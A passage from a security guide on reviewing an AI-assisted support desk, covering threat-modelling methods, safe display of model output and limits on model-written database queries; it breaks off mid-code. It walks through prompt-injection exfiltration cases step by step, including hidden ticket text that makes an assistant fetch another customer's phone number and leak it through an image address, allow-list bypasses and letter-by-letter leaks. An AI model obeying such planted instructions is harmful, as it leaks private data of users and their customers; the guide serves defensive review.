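The main reason to prefer the Rule of Two to the trifecta is that it also covers harmful changes. In *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison says that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes Meta's addition. He objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". A reviewer should therefore count a company's public help page as a sensitive system if an assistant can edit it. Even if the assistant has no private data, an attacker could use it to publish a false address for returns.

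Neither rule covers mistakes by the agent. Van hamme and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid query but leaves out the payment condition, so it cancels paid bookings too, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. This mistake doesn't require any text from an outsider, so an agent with only properties B and C, which the Rule of Two allows, could also make it. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

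Human approval, Meta's usual fallback, is less reliable than it appears. Willison (2026) describes a test published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous request while using its coding tool. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas Anthropic's automated check would have blocked 89%. A confirmation box should therefore justify a lighter review only if it shows the exact recipient and content and appears rarely enough that staff still read it.

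Better models might make these rules less necessary. Meta presents its rule as a measure to use until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In a related evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models running with the automated check. But this result comes from a coding tool, so the vendor of a support desk would need evidence from its own product.

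OpenAI's guide has a concept that helps in deciding how deep a review should go, the "maximum completed effect". This is the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For each path that an outsider can influence, the reviewer can ask whether the sink could expose private data or change anything important before such a decision. If it could, the path needs a deep review. The reviewer should ask the same question about mistakes, since a sink can do harm without an attacker.

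On the support desk, 20 of the 44 paths need a deep review. They end at five sinks: the browser, the database and the three plugins. A control at the sink works the same way wherever the text came from, so five deep reviews cover all 20 paths. The other 11 paths open to outsiders lead to the notification, the export and the log, where the reviewer mostly has to confirm that the text stays plain text and that only the right people can read it. The remaining 13 paths carry only insiders' text and need no separate deep review.

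The team can also reduce the review work by changing the design. Willison finds that vendors usually fix this kind of leak by blocking the route by which data leaves. For instance, if the support desk stopped loading outside images, the browser review would be shorter, and customers would probably not miss much.

### STRIDE and methods made for AI

For a deep review, many teams use STRIDE, a threat-modelling method from Microsoft. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst asks which of the six could happen to each element of a data flow diagram.

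STRIDE has no category for input text that changes a program's behaviour by acting as instructions, and adapting the method for AI doesn't always fill that gap. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI to a real system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, while the other two found it in all four processes that used AI. None of the three identified improper output handling or excessive agency, the central risks at the support desk's five deep sinks. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which findings matched which OWASP risks. Even so, it suggests that an "AI-aware" method may not cover the output side.

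Aviv and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 48 threats to AP2 that they had catalogued with MAESTRO, a framework for systems of AI agents. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model carries out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. It found 19 of the threats in full and 13 in part, and missed 16. It missed only one of the nine threats involving false authority, but four of the seven involving accountability. None of its 124 suggestions was new to the catalogue. The comparison somewhat favours MAESTRO, because that framework produced the list of threats, and a skilled person using STRIDE might do better than the tool. Still, the results suggest that STRIDE finds many of the threats but misses some important ones.

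*STRIDE-AI* (2026) reinterprets the six categories for AI. Tampering, for example, also covers contaminating training data, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions. That last definition is too narrow for the support desk, where elevation of privilege could simply mean that a stranger's ticket triggers an action with a staff member's rights.

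MATRA fits the support desk better because it starts from the harm. The team lists what it needs to protect, chooses the worst outcomes and works backwards to the events each one requires. For a leak, the attacker's text must influence the model and the data must get out. The team rates each requirement by its easiest route, then takes the lower rating as the likelihood of the attack. The container without network access therefore made no difference in the booking example, because other ways out for the data were equally easy. MATRA also covers accidents. In the booking example, giving the agent a read-only database account reduced the risk of corrupted records from 6 to 3.

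A team that already knows STRIDE probably doesn't need to replace it. It can apply STRIDE to the five deep sinks and ask two more questions about each: could an outsider's text steer this action, and what would happen if the model made a mistake on its own? The process should also be simple. Developers at the company Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied said that regular use would require templates, short training and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

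### Changes that require a new review

The map is correct only until someone changes the product. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new environment to run in. The source-by-sink table shows how much each change adds:

- A new plugin usually adds both a row and a column, because the model reads its results and sends it requests. One more plugin for the support desk's assistant would add 13 paths.
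- A new data source, such as web search results that the product adds to the assistant's context, adds a row. For the assistant, that means six paths.
- A new display surface, such as a mobile app, adds a column. The app may also treat Markdown differently from the web page.
- A new model adds no paths, but the team can no longer rely on earlier tests of how the model responds to hostile text.

Some changes are less visible. An update may let a previously read-only plugin change data. OpenAI advises blocking the new action until the plugin's owner has reviewed it. A change to a shared account, cache or store can alter which tenants a sink can reach, so the team should repeat step 3.

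Even rewording a prompt can create a security risk. Aviv and colleagues describe an attack scenario in which a release changes only the prompt of an agent that checks spending limits, making the agent more likely to accept exceptions. A malicious merchant can then obtain authority to charge $80 for a purchase that the user had capped at $50. Reviewing every prompt edit in depth would be impractical, but an edit to a prompt that decides what the model may do should be reviewed as carefully as a change to code. Moving that decision into code altogether would be safer.

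The team should also record the assumptions behind each basic review. W3C advises asking what threat would appear if an assumption were false. On the support desk, the notification needs only a basic review because it is plain text. If a designer later adds formatting and images, the notification becomes a sixth sink that needs a deep review, even though the model has not changed.

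## Checking how model output is displayed

The browser is one of the support desk's five sinks that need a deep review, because strangers can influence what it displays. A reviewer should check whether output can run as code in the page, and whether it can make the browser send private data to an outsider without running any code. Protection against the first fault often does nothing to prevent the second, which accounts for most of the incidents below.

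### How an answer becomes a web page

The assistant writes its summary in Markdown. A conversion library turns the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser then displays headings, loads images and runs scripts. Markdown can contain raw HTML, and some converters pass it through unchanged. If a ticket causes the assistant to include a script in its summary, an unprotected page will run it. This is cross-site scripting, as in the shop's order form.

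In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that DeepSeek's chat page ran scripts from the model's answers. Such a script could read the token that kept the user logged in, and anyone with that token could take over the account. DeepSeek has since fixed the fault.

### Encoding and sanitising

If a feature doesn't need formatting, the page should encode the whole answer and show it as plain text. React and Vue, two popular tools for building web pages, encode text by default. Both can also insert raw HTML, which bypasses the encoding. Developers often use this option to display converted Markdown. In React, the option is a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Searching the code for these raw HTML options is a quick way to find the places to check.

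A page that displays headings and links can't encode everything, so it needs a sanitiser, a program that removes dangerous parts of HTML. The sanitiser should have an allow-list of permitted tags, attributes and types of web address, and delete everything else. A block-list is weaker because its author has to think of every dangerous tag, including those that browsers will support in future.

The HTML sanitiser must run after the conversion from Markdown to HTML. A Markdown link can have an address that starts with "javascript:", which makes the browser run code when someone clicks the link. Before conversion, the link contains no HTML, so the sanitiser leaves it alone. The sanitiser should also run after any other step that changes the HTML, such as one that turns ticket numbers into links, since that step could introduce another fault.

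Some products search the Markdown for dangerous patterns instead, but Markdown often has several notations for the same thing. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed reference-style links, which put the address on a separate line. Both notations become the same HTML tag, so one rule applied to the HTML would have caught both.

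A content security policy adds a second layer of protection. The server sends this set of rules with the page to limit where the browser may load scripts, images and other content from. A strict policy also blocks scripts inside the page unless the server has marked them as its own, so a script that gets past the sanitiser still won't run. Policies that permit all scripts inside the page, usually to keep old code working, give little protection against this fault.

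### Answers that appear while the model is writing

Chat products usually display an answer as the model writes it, so a check that waits for the finished answer can come too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. Microsoft wrapped each finished answer in a code block so that the browser would treat any HTML as text. But while the model was still writing, the page briefly interpreted the raw HTML, and the browser requested an image as soon as its tag appeared. By the time the code block was added, the browser had already sent the request, with the title of one of the user's emails in the image's address.

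Leaking even an email's title can matter, because some titles contain login codes. The victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained the attacker's instructions as a search query. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical and fixed it.

Varonis advises sanitising output at the moment of display. When an answer arrives in fragments, sanitising each one separately is unreliable, because a tag can begin in one fragment and end in the next. It is safer to sanitise all the text received so far every time the page updates. This repeats some work, but most answers are short enough that users are unlikely to notice.

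### Diagrams and model-written interfaces

Some products let a model describe a diagram in text, which a library such as Mermaid then draws. The result is usually an SVG, an image format that can contain links, scripts and images from other sites. Pages often insert the diagram after sanitising the rest of the answer, so the SVG may never pass through the sanitiser. Mermaid's default security setting encodes HTML in labels and disables clicks, and a reviewer should confirm that nobody has relaxed it. The reviewer should also check the security settings of formula libraries, because some formula notations have commands for links and images.

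A product may also let the model write a small interface, such as a chart with buttons. A sanitiser doesn't work here because it would remove the scripts the interface needs. The usual solution is an isolated frame, a page within the page that the browser treats as belonging to a different site. Scripts in the frame can run, but they can't read the main page or the staff member's login token.

To isolate the content, the frame's HTML `sandbox` attribute should allow scripts but not "same-origin" access, because a frame with both permissions lets a script inside remove the restrictions if the content comes from the product's own domain. A sandboxed frame can still contact other sites, so it needs a content security policy that blocks outside requests. The reviewer should also test whether a script can navigate the frame to an outside address. The main page should treat messages from the frame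 as untrusted and never count a click on a model-written "Approve" button as the user's approval of a payment.

### How a ticket can leak data without a script

The second fault needs only an image. On the support desk, an attack could go like this:

1. An outsider emails a ticket that looks like a complaint about a delivery. Hidden text asks for another customer's phone number and a "status image" at the end of the summary.
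2. A staff member opens the ticket. The assistant follows the hidden text and looks up the phone number with the customer-records plugin.
3. The assistant ends its summary with a Markdown image. The image's web address leads to the outsider's server and includes the phone number.
4. The page converts the Markdown to HTML. The sanitiser leaves the image in place, because images are on its allow-list.
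5. The browser requests the image, and the outsider reads the phone number in the server's log.

The staff member may see a broken image or nothing at all. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the outsider needs no special equipment.

A feature can pass every test for cross-site scripting and still leak customer data through automatic image requests, even when every component works as its makers intended. DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser, removes scripts but by default keeps images from other sites, because an image can't run code in the page. Browsers may also fetch fonts, background pictures and the still frame of a video without a click, so a rule that covers only the image tag is too narrow.

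### Leaks through images in chat and email products

The filter that missed reference-style links was one of the defences that failed in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Security sent an email whose instructions read like an ordinary business request, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. The instructions also asked Copilot not to mention the email. When the user later asked a question, Copilot retrieved the email and put private data into an image's address.

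Copilot's content security policy at first stopped the leak because it blocked images from unknown domains. But it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives to create a preview. The researchers pointed the image at that service, which forwarded the request to their server. According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

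ForcedLeak was an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The attacker submitted instructions through a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent added an image whose address contained the email addresses of other potential customers. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, explains that Salesforce's content security policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain and received the data. Salesforce corrected the policy and added a check that stops the agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

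In January 2026 the email application Superhuman turned out to have a similar gap. Its policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can accept answers through its web address, so the application's request for the "image" submitted the user's data to the attacker's form. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the hidden instructions presented the form as a way for the user to give feedback on search results. The attack took content from dozens of emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman has fixed the gap.

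Security researchers found all of these flaws, so the cases aren't evidence of how often criminals use the method. But the method worked even against large companies that had already thought about it. Microsoft, Salesforce and Superhuman each had a content security policy that blocked unknown domains, and in each case an entry on the allow-list made it possible to bypass the policy.

### Requests from emails and chat apps

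Output can also cause an automatic request after it leaves the product's page. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works with a user's files and messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it sent messages to the user's own inbox without asking. Those messages could contain outside images, which loaded when the user opened the message.

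This could expose whole files, because Copilot Cowork could create download links that work without a login. An injected instruction could put one of those links into an image's address, and the outsider would then find the link in a server log and download the file. When an email loads images, it sends information to the server that hosts them, even if the user is the only recipient. Emails to oneself probably needed no approval because they look like the safest messages an agent could send.

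Link previews in chat apps create a similar problem. When someone posts a link, apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch the page to show its title and a picture. If an agent posts a link with private data in the address, the preview sends the data out before anyone clicks. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that the open-source agent OpenClaw was exposed to this on Telegram by default, although one setting turns the previews off. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do about it*, had already passed on Rehberger's advice that developers can disable previews for the messages their apps post to Slack.

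The risk depends on both the agent and the chat app, so a vendor has to test each combination. For example, the support desk's notification email is plain text, but if the vendor later sends the same text to a chat channel, the app may preview any web address in it.

### Why lists of allowed domains fail

A list of allowed domains controls which server receives a request but not who can read the data afterwards, because many reputable domains let anyone store data on them. Google's chatbot Bard, for example, allowed images only from Google's own domains, but Willison notes in *Hacking Google Bard* that anyone can run a small program on script.google.com and collect what it receives. Google's programming tool Antigravity was an easier target because the default list for its browser included webhook.site, a service whose main purpose is to record incoming requests.

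A vendor's own domain can have the same weakness. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only listed domains, including Anthropic's API. Researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions containing the key to their own Anthropic account. According to Willison, the agent then uploaded the user's files to that account, using only approved addresses.

Other allowed domains also forward requests. A year after EchoLeak used the Teams service this way, SearchLeak did the same with Bing's image search. Copilot's policy allowed Bing, and Bing's server fetched whatever image address it received. A browser applies the content security policy again if an allowed site redirects it elsewhere, but it cannot control requests made by the allowed site's own server. Application code that checks only the first address can also miss ordinary redirects.

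Simple mistakes can also undermine a list of trusted domains. Salesforce's list included an expired domain. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* describes an error in the programming tool Claude Code, which checked only whether a domain started with a trusted name, so an attacker could register a longer domain with the same beginning. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.

A short list of domains can still work if each one serves only files the vendor has published. For each domain, the reviewer should find out whether an outsider can store or read data there, whether the server fetches URLs on request, and who is responsible for renewing the domain. By these criteria, a large shared domain such as docs.google.com should never be on the list.

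### Blocking, restricting and proxying images

The simplest control is to display no remote images in model output. Google does this in its assistant Gemini, according to Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*. Support staff may object because customers often send screenshots. The page can still show those screenshots next to the summary, as long as it loads them from the vendor's own storage and the model doesn't write their URLs.

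A strict content security policy should back up this rule by allowing images only from a host that serves the vendor's own files. The browser enforces the policy while an answer is still arriving, including on tags that the sanitiser missed. The policy's main limitation is that it applies only to the web page, not to the same text in an email or a chat app. A mobile app that draws its own interface may also ignore it.

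An image proxy is a server that fetches outside images on the browser's behalf. It hides the staff member's network address from the outsider, but it still requests the full image address, including the customer's phone number. It can make the problem worse because the content security policy has to allow the proxy, which then forwards requests as the Teams service did. In its advice on Notion's AI features, PromptArmor warns that the service delivering images must not become a way around the policy.

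A proxy helps if it never fetches an address the model wrote. For example, the support desk could download a ticket's images when the ticket arrives and show staff the saved copies. The downloads happen before the assistant looks up any customer records, so the requests can't contain them.

None of these controls stops a leak through a link that the user clicks. Checkmarx reported this problem in Gemini to Google, which replied that a fix was not feasible. Google removes links it knows to be malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain. Microsoft says it blocks leaks through Markdown images and some untrusted links. But when Checkmarx reported an image leak in Copilot Chat, Microsoft decided it was not a security vulnerability, partly because the leak required several unusual steps from the user and did not work reliably.

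There is therefore no agreed standard for clickable links. A reasonable rule for the support desk is to make a link clickable only if it leads to the vendor's own site or appears verbatim in the ticket. The page can show any other address as plain text. This would be slightly less convenient for staff, but a ticket summary rarely needs a link that wasn't in the ticket.

### OpenAI's check on web addresses

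A product that browses the web can't limit itself to a few domains, so a rule OpenAI described in January 2026 checks the exact address instead. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages, much as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded it. Otherwise ChatGPT has to try another site or warn the user, who decides whether to open the address.

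An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If an attacker gets the model to add a phone number to an address, the resulting address will almost certainly be new, and the check will stop it. The check works even on a trusted domain, so it would have caught the Google Forms attack on Superhuman.

The check still allows a slower leak. Rehberger's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (Embrace The Red) describes how an attacker could publish one page for each letter and digit, wait for the crawler to record all 36, and then get the agent to visit them in an order that spells out a secret. With *k* permitted addresses and *n* requests in a known order, an attacker can distinguish up to *kⁿ* messages. Six requests are enough to convey a six-character code using the 36 pages, and two are enough to convey any six-digit number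 using 1,000 recorded pages.

Rehberger suggests caching pages for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would hinder the attacker but not close the leak, since a larger website could supply different addresses for each position in the code. The rule is still a large improvement, because it stops an attacker from taking a whole email in one request.

A good check also has to be in every product. OpenAI added an earlier version to ChatGPT in December 2023, but Rehberger found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. In April 2026, three months after the company described the new rule, researchers reported that OpenAI's agent Codex could leak emails through an image that pointed to a Google Form. An address filled with a user's emails would not have been in the crawler's records, so Codex probably did not apply the check to that image. PromptArmor's *Codex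 for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* says OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

### The flaw in Claude's page-fetching rule

Anthropic applied a related rule to Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it or Anthropic's search tool had returned it, so it couldn't add private data to an address and then visit the result. But the tool also accepted links in pages it had already fetched.

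Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how Ayush Paul used that exception in July. Paul built a site with a false notice that AI assistants had to provide the user's name to enter. Instructions on the site told Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, and each page had links for the next letter. Claude's requests gradually spelled out the user's name in the site's log, and the attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by preventing the tool from following links from pages it had fetched.

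Claude leaked the data in this attack through its choice of links, without composing any address itself, so a rule about where addresses come from can't fully prevent this kind of leak. The size of the leak depends on how many permitted addresses an outsider can supply, and when. Paul's site could create new links after each choice, so the leak could continue for as long as Claude kept following them. Under OpenAI's rule, an attacker has to publish every address in advance and wait for the crawler. Limiting the number of requests helps in both cases, because each request can reveal only a little.

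Other companies that build products on Anthropic's API may still have the gap. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese version of its developer guide, lists links from previously fetched pages among the sources the tool accepts by default. Developers can exclude these links with the `url_sources` setting. They should also set a maximum number of fetches, since there is no default limit. The tool refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless that secret appears in the developer's instructions or a user's message. An earlier English version, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

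### How the controls compare

The table below gives estimates of how each control would have performed if the product had applied it where the leak occurred. The estimates are based on the published descriptions, not on tests.

| Case | No remote images | Policy allowing only the vendor's own image files | Image proxy that accepts any address | OpenAI's address check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
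| SearchLeak | Stops it, if the rule applies while the answer arrives | Stops it | No effect | Stops it, if the check runs before each request |
| ForcedLeak | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Superhuman | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Copilot Cowork | Stops it, if the rule covers emails the agent sends | No effect in a separate mail program | No effect | Stops it, if the check runs before the agent sends the email |
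| Link previews in chat apps | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it, if the check runs before the agent posts the link |
| Link that the user clicks | No effect | No effect | No effect | Warns the user |
| Letter-by-letter leak through Claude's page fetching | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces it, because the attacker must publish the pages in advance |

For the support desk, the best choice is to block remote images and add the strict policy. Both take little work, and together they cover every image leak in the product's own page. OpenAI's check covers more cases, but it needs a large and current record of the public web, which few companies have. A smaller vendor can get much of the benefit by letting its product load an address only if the complete address is on a fixed list approved by its staff.

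### Baseline checks for displayed output

Most of these checks don't need the model. The tester can put hostile text directly into the code that displays answers, which gives the same result every time, whereas tests of the model itself need many repetitions. To check for automatic requests, the tester can include in the text an address on a web server that logs requests. If the log stays empty, the page has made no request to that address.

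The checks apply to internal tools as well. The tester should repeat them on each surface that displays output, including mobile apps.

| Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Where the feature needs no formatting, a test script appears on the screen as ordinary characters. |
| Sanitising | The sanitiser uses an allow-list and runs after Markdown conversion and every other change to the HTML. Test scripts and "javascript:" links do nothing, even after a click. |
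| Scripts in the page | The content security policy blocks a test script that the tester inserts with the sanitiser turned off. |
| Streaming | When the test text arrives in small fragments, with tags split between them, no script runs and the server log stays empty. |
| Diagrams and formulas | Labels, links and images in a test diagram or formula run no code and cause no outside requests. |
| Model-written interfaces | The interface runs in an isolated frame. A test script inside it can't read the main page, contact the test server or approve an action. |
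| Automatic requests | Test images, fonts, background pictures and videos leave the server log empty, in both Markdown and raw HTML. |
| Allowed domains | Each domain in the policy has a named owner and a recorded reason. None lets outsiders store or read data, and none fetches or forwards addresses on request. |
| Clickable links | A link is clickable only if it leads to the vendor's own site or matches an address in the source text exactly. |
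| Emails and chat messages | After the product sends a test message and the tester opens it, the server log stays empty. This includes messages to the user's own inbox. |
| Page fetching | If the model can open web pages, code outside the model checks every address, rejects links found in fetched pages and limits the number of requests. |

If the product fails the check on automatic requests, the team should fix it before release. The fix is usually a small change to the sanitiser and the policy.

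## Checking database queries written by a model

The support desk's question box runs database queries written by a model. A reviewer should find out what these queries can execute and whose data they can return. The database itself has to enforce limits on both, because models write wrong queries even for honest questions, and filters that inspect query text have repeatedly let dangerous queries through.

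### From a question to an answer

A question box usually works in four steps:

1. The application sends the model the question and the schema, which is a description of the database's tables and columns. Many products add a glossary, for example to explain which tickets count as refund requests.
2. The model writes a query. In an example from Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, "how many" becomes a count and "in 2023" becomes a condition on the year column.
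3. The application sends the query to the database, which runs it with the rights of the application's account.
4. The application adds the resulting rows to the model's context, and the model answers or writes a follow-up query.

Text from outsiders can enter through the question, the glossary and the rows in step 4. But the model can also write a wrong query when no attacker is involved. In the best published result that Dave and colleagues found on BIRD, a benchmark based on 95 real-world databases, only 81.67% of queries returned the right data. A wrong query mostly produces a wrong answer if the database belongs to one company, but in a shared database it can also return another company's data.

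### Parameterised queries and fixed templates

A parameterised query protects only a command that a programmer wrote, so it offers little protection when a model writes the whole statement. The application can still pass a date or a name as a parameter, but the model chooses the tables, columns and conditions, which determine what the query reads. A question box that uses a model to write SQL is designed to run arbitrary SQL based on user input. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) points out that a traditional application would never do this, because it is essentially SQL injection.

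Parameterised queries do work if the model only fills in values. For the support desk, a programmer could write this template:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM tickets
WHERE tenant_id = :tenant AND category = :category
  AND created_at >= :start AND created_at < :end
```

The model chooses the template, the category and the dates. Ordinary code checks that the category exists and the dates make sense, then takes `:tenant` from the staff member's login. The source of the tenant value matters most, because if the model supplied it, a correctly parameterised query could still count any company's tickets.

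The disadvantage is that staff can only ask questions that someone has prepared for. Bytebase's *Top Open Source Multi Database MCP Servers* describes a plugin from Google that works with fixed, reviewed queries and can take identity values from the user's login. Bytebase, which has a competing product, warns that such a plugin may also include a ready-made tool for running any SQL, possibly with no read-only mode, row limit or timeout. A reviewer should check that any such tool is switched off. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server falls between fixed queries and unrestricted SQL. It exposes only the tables, views and stored procedures that a developer has listed, and limits access to them by role (Microsoft, 2026).

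Before reviewing generated SQL, a team should check whether the feature needs it. If twenty query templates would answer most of the questions staff asked during a trial, templates are probably the better design. The remaining checks are for features that need free-form queries.

### What a generated query can execute

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Pedro and colleagues on "prompt-to-SQL injection", in which crafted input makes a model write unauthorised queries. Three years after that study, products still had this fault in its simplest form.

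SQLBot answers questions about a company's data. According to *CVE-2026-33324 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), SQLBot pasted the user's question into the prompt and ran the SQL the model returned without checking it. With a PostgreSQL database, any logged-in user could use this flaw to run programs on the server, because one form of PostgreSQL's `COPY` command starts a program. Version 1.7.1 fixed the flaw.

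Attackers could exploit an earlier SQLBot flaw without a hostile question. According to *CVE-2026-32622* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, any logged-in user could upload a spreadsheet of business terms because the upload lacked a permission check. SQLBot later copied those terms into the model's instructions, so an attacker could hide instructions in a definition and wait for a colleague to ask something ordinary. Version 1.6.0 fixed this. Anyone who can edit the support desk's glossary can influence every query, so the team should control those edits as it controls changes to code.

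### Why filters on the query text keep failing

OSV's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) reports that the database agent in Langroid, a framework for building applications on language models, ran the model's SQL without checking it. An attacker could run programs on the server if the database account had enough privileges, and could deliver the malicious text through data that the agent read. The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

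Langroid fixed this in version 0.63.0 by parsing each query and allowing only SELECT statements, which read data. A parser breaks a query into its grammatical parts, so it can identify the type of statement more reliably than a search for forbidden words. Langroid also added a list of dangerous text patterns.

The parser worked as intended, but a SELECT can call functions, and some PostgreSQL functions read files on the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-50180* (2026) lists several that were missing from Langroid's patterns. Version 0.64.0 addressed this with new patterns. OSV's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) describes how an attacker could get past them by writing a function's name in another form that PostgreSQL accepts, such as in quotation marks. Version 0.65.1 fixed that. The first of the three entries appeared on 1 June 2026 and the other two on 9 July.

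A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but only if the check covers the whole query. Postgres MCP Pro, a database plugin, validated function names in its restricted mode. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), it did not check functions in the FROM clause, the part of a query that normally names the tables, so a query could call a file-reading function there.

Large vendors have had the same problem. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that an incomplete list of forbidden inputs in Amazon's PostgreSQL plugin could let hostile content change data even in read-only mode. In Amazon's MySQL plugin, a comment inside the SQL could hide a statement from the read-only check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the database user's permissions are the effective boundary.

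A parser is still worth having because it stops many mistakes early and gives the application a clear error to report. But a team that relies on it alone assumes that its filter has no gap like the ones in these four products.

### Giving the question box its own database role

A database account, which PostgreSQL calls a role, has a set of permissions. AWS describes a dedicated role with minimal privileges as the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. For read-only use, AWS recommends permission to connect, to use the necessary schemas (named groups of tables in PostgreSQL) and to read from them. The application should never connect as a superuser, an administrator whom the database exempts from most checks.

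The database role's privileges determined how serious several of these flaws were. For example, a `COPY` command that starts a program could get past the default read-only mode of Amazon's PostgreSQL plugin. But AWS (2026) lists an installation as affected only if its role was a superuser or had the right to run programs on the server. Under an ordinary role, the command would have failed with an error. PostgreSQL also reserves its file-reading functions for privileged roles by default.

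Permissions can also cover single columns. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, an ordinary user who requests a whole table of accounts gets an error, because the user isn't allowed to read the column of password hashes. The same user can read the other columns by naming them in the query. The support desk's question box probably needs a ticket's date, category and status, but not the customer's phone number.

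A read-only role also prevents mistakes such as the query that closes all old tickets. It stops attackers from using database writes to pass on private data, a risk Willison (2025) notes. On the support desk, for instance, a query with write access could copy one customer's details into another customer's ticket.

A database role with only read permission on tables can still change data, because a SELECT can call a function that writes. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's rights, but it runs a "security definer" function with the owner's rights. By default, every role can execute new functions unless someone withdraws that right. The reviewer should therefore list the functions that the question box's role can execute, especially those the company wrote.

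### Several statements in one request

Some database libraries accept several statements in one request, separated by semicolons. Datadog Security Labs found that this made it possible to bypass the read-only mode of a PostgreSQL plugin that Anthropic had published as a reference for other developers. The plugin ran the model's SQL inside a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL blocks changes to data, and then cancelled the transaction. But the SQL could contain one statement that ended the transaction, followed by another that deleted every table.

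A restricted role would have prevented the deletion, but not a second problem that Datadog found. The plugin kept database connections open and reused them for later requests. A hostile request could set the query time limit to one millisecond, and other users' queries on the same connection would fail until the plugin replaced it.

Datadog's fix sends the SQL as a prepared statement, the mechanism behind parameterised queries. This helps even though there are no values to separate from the SQL, because PostgreSQL allows only one SQL command in each prepared statement. The fixed plugin also discards the connection after each request.

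A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the plugin's release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the plugin, but the published package remained vulnerable. In August 2025 people were still downloading the package about 21,000 times a week. A reviewer should check which database plugin a product installs, since an archived one may never receive another fix.

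### Time and size limits

A harmless-looking SELECT can overload a database. If a query combines every ticket with every other ticket, 2,000 tickets produce about four million rows. The database should stop any generated query that runs for more than a few seconds.

PostgreSQL has a setting that limits how long a query can run, but a session can change its own limit, as Datadog's example shows. The application should therefore also run its own timer and cancel the query from outside the session. A session can also switch off a role's default of read-only transactions, but the role cannot grant itself permissions it lacks.

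The application should also limit both the number of rows and the total amount of data it reads from the result, because a query can combine the text of a thousand tickets into one cell. These limits protect the service and reduce the size of a leak, but they do not restrict whose data the query returns. For example, a count of every tenant's tickets fits in one short row.

### Whose data a generated query can return

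Suppose the support desk has two tenants. Tenant A has 1,200 tickets and tenant B has 800. A staff member at tenant A asks how many tickets there are, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM tickets
```

The query is a single SELECT, calls no dangerous function and runs in milliseconds, so it passes every check so far. But the model left out the condition that limits the count to tenant A. The database returns 2,000, and the staff member gets a wrong answer that looks plausible. Anyone who knows tenant A's real total can subtract it and learn that tenant B has 800 tickets. If the question had been about recent complaints, the answer could have quoted tenant B's customers.

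Row-level security makes the database apply the missing condition itself. A developer attaches a rule, called a policy, to the table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tenant ON tickets
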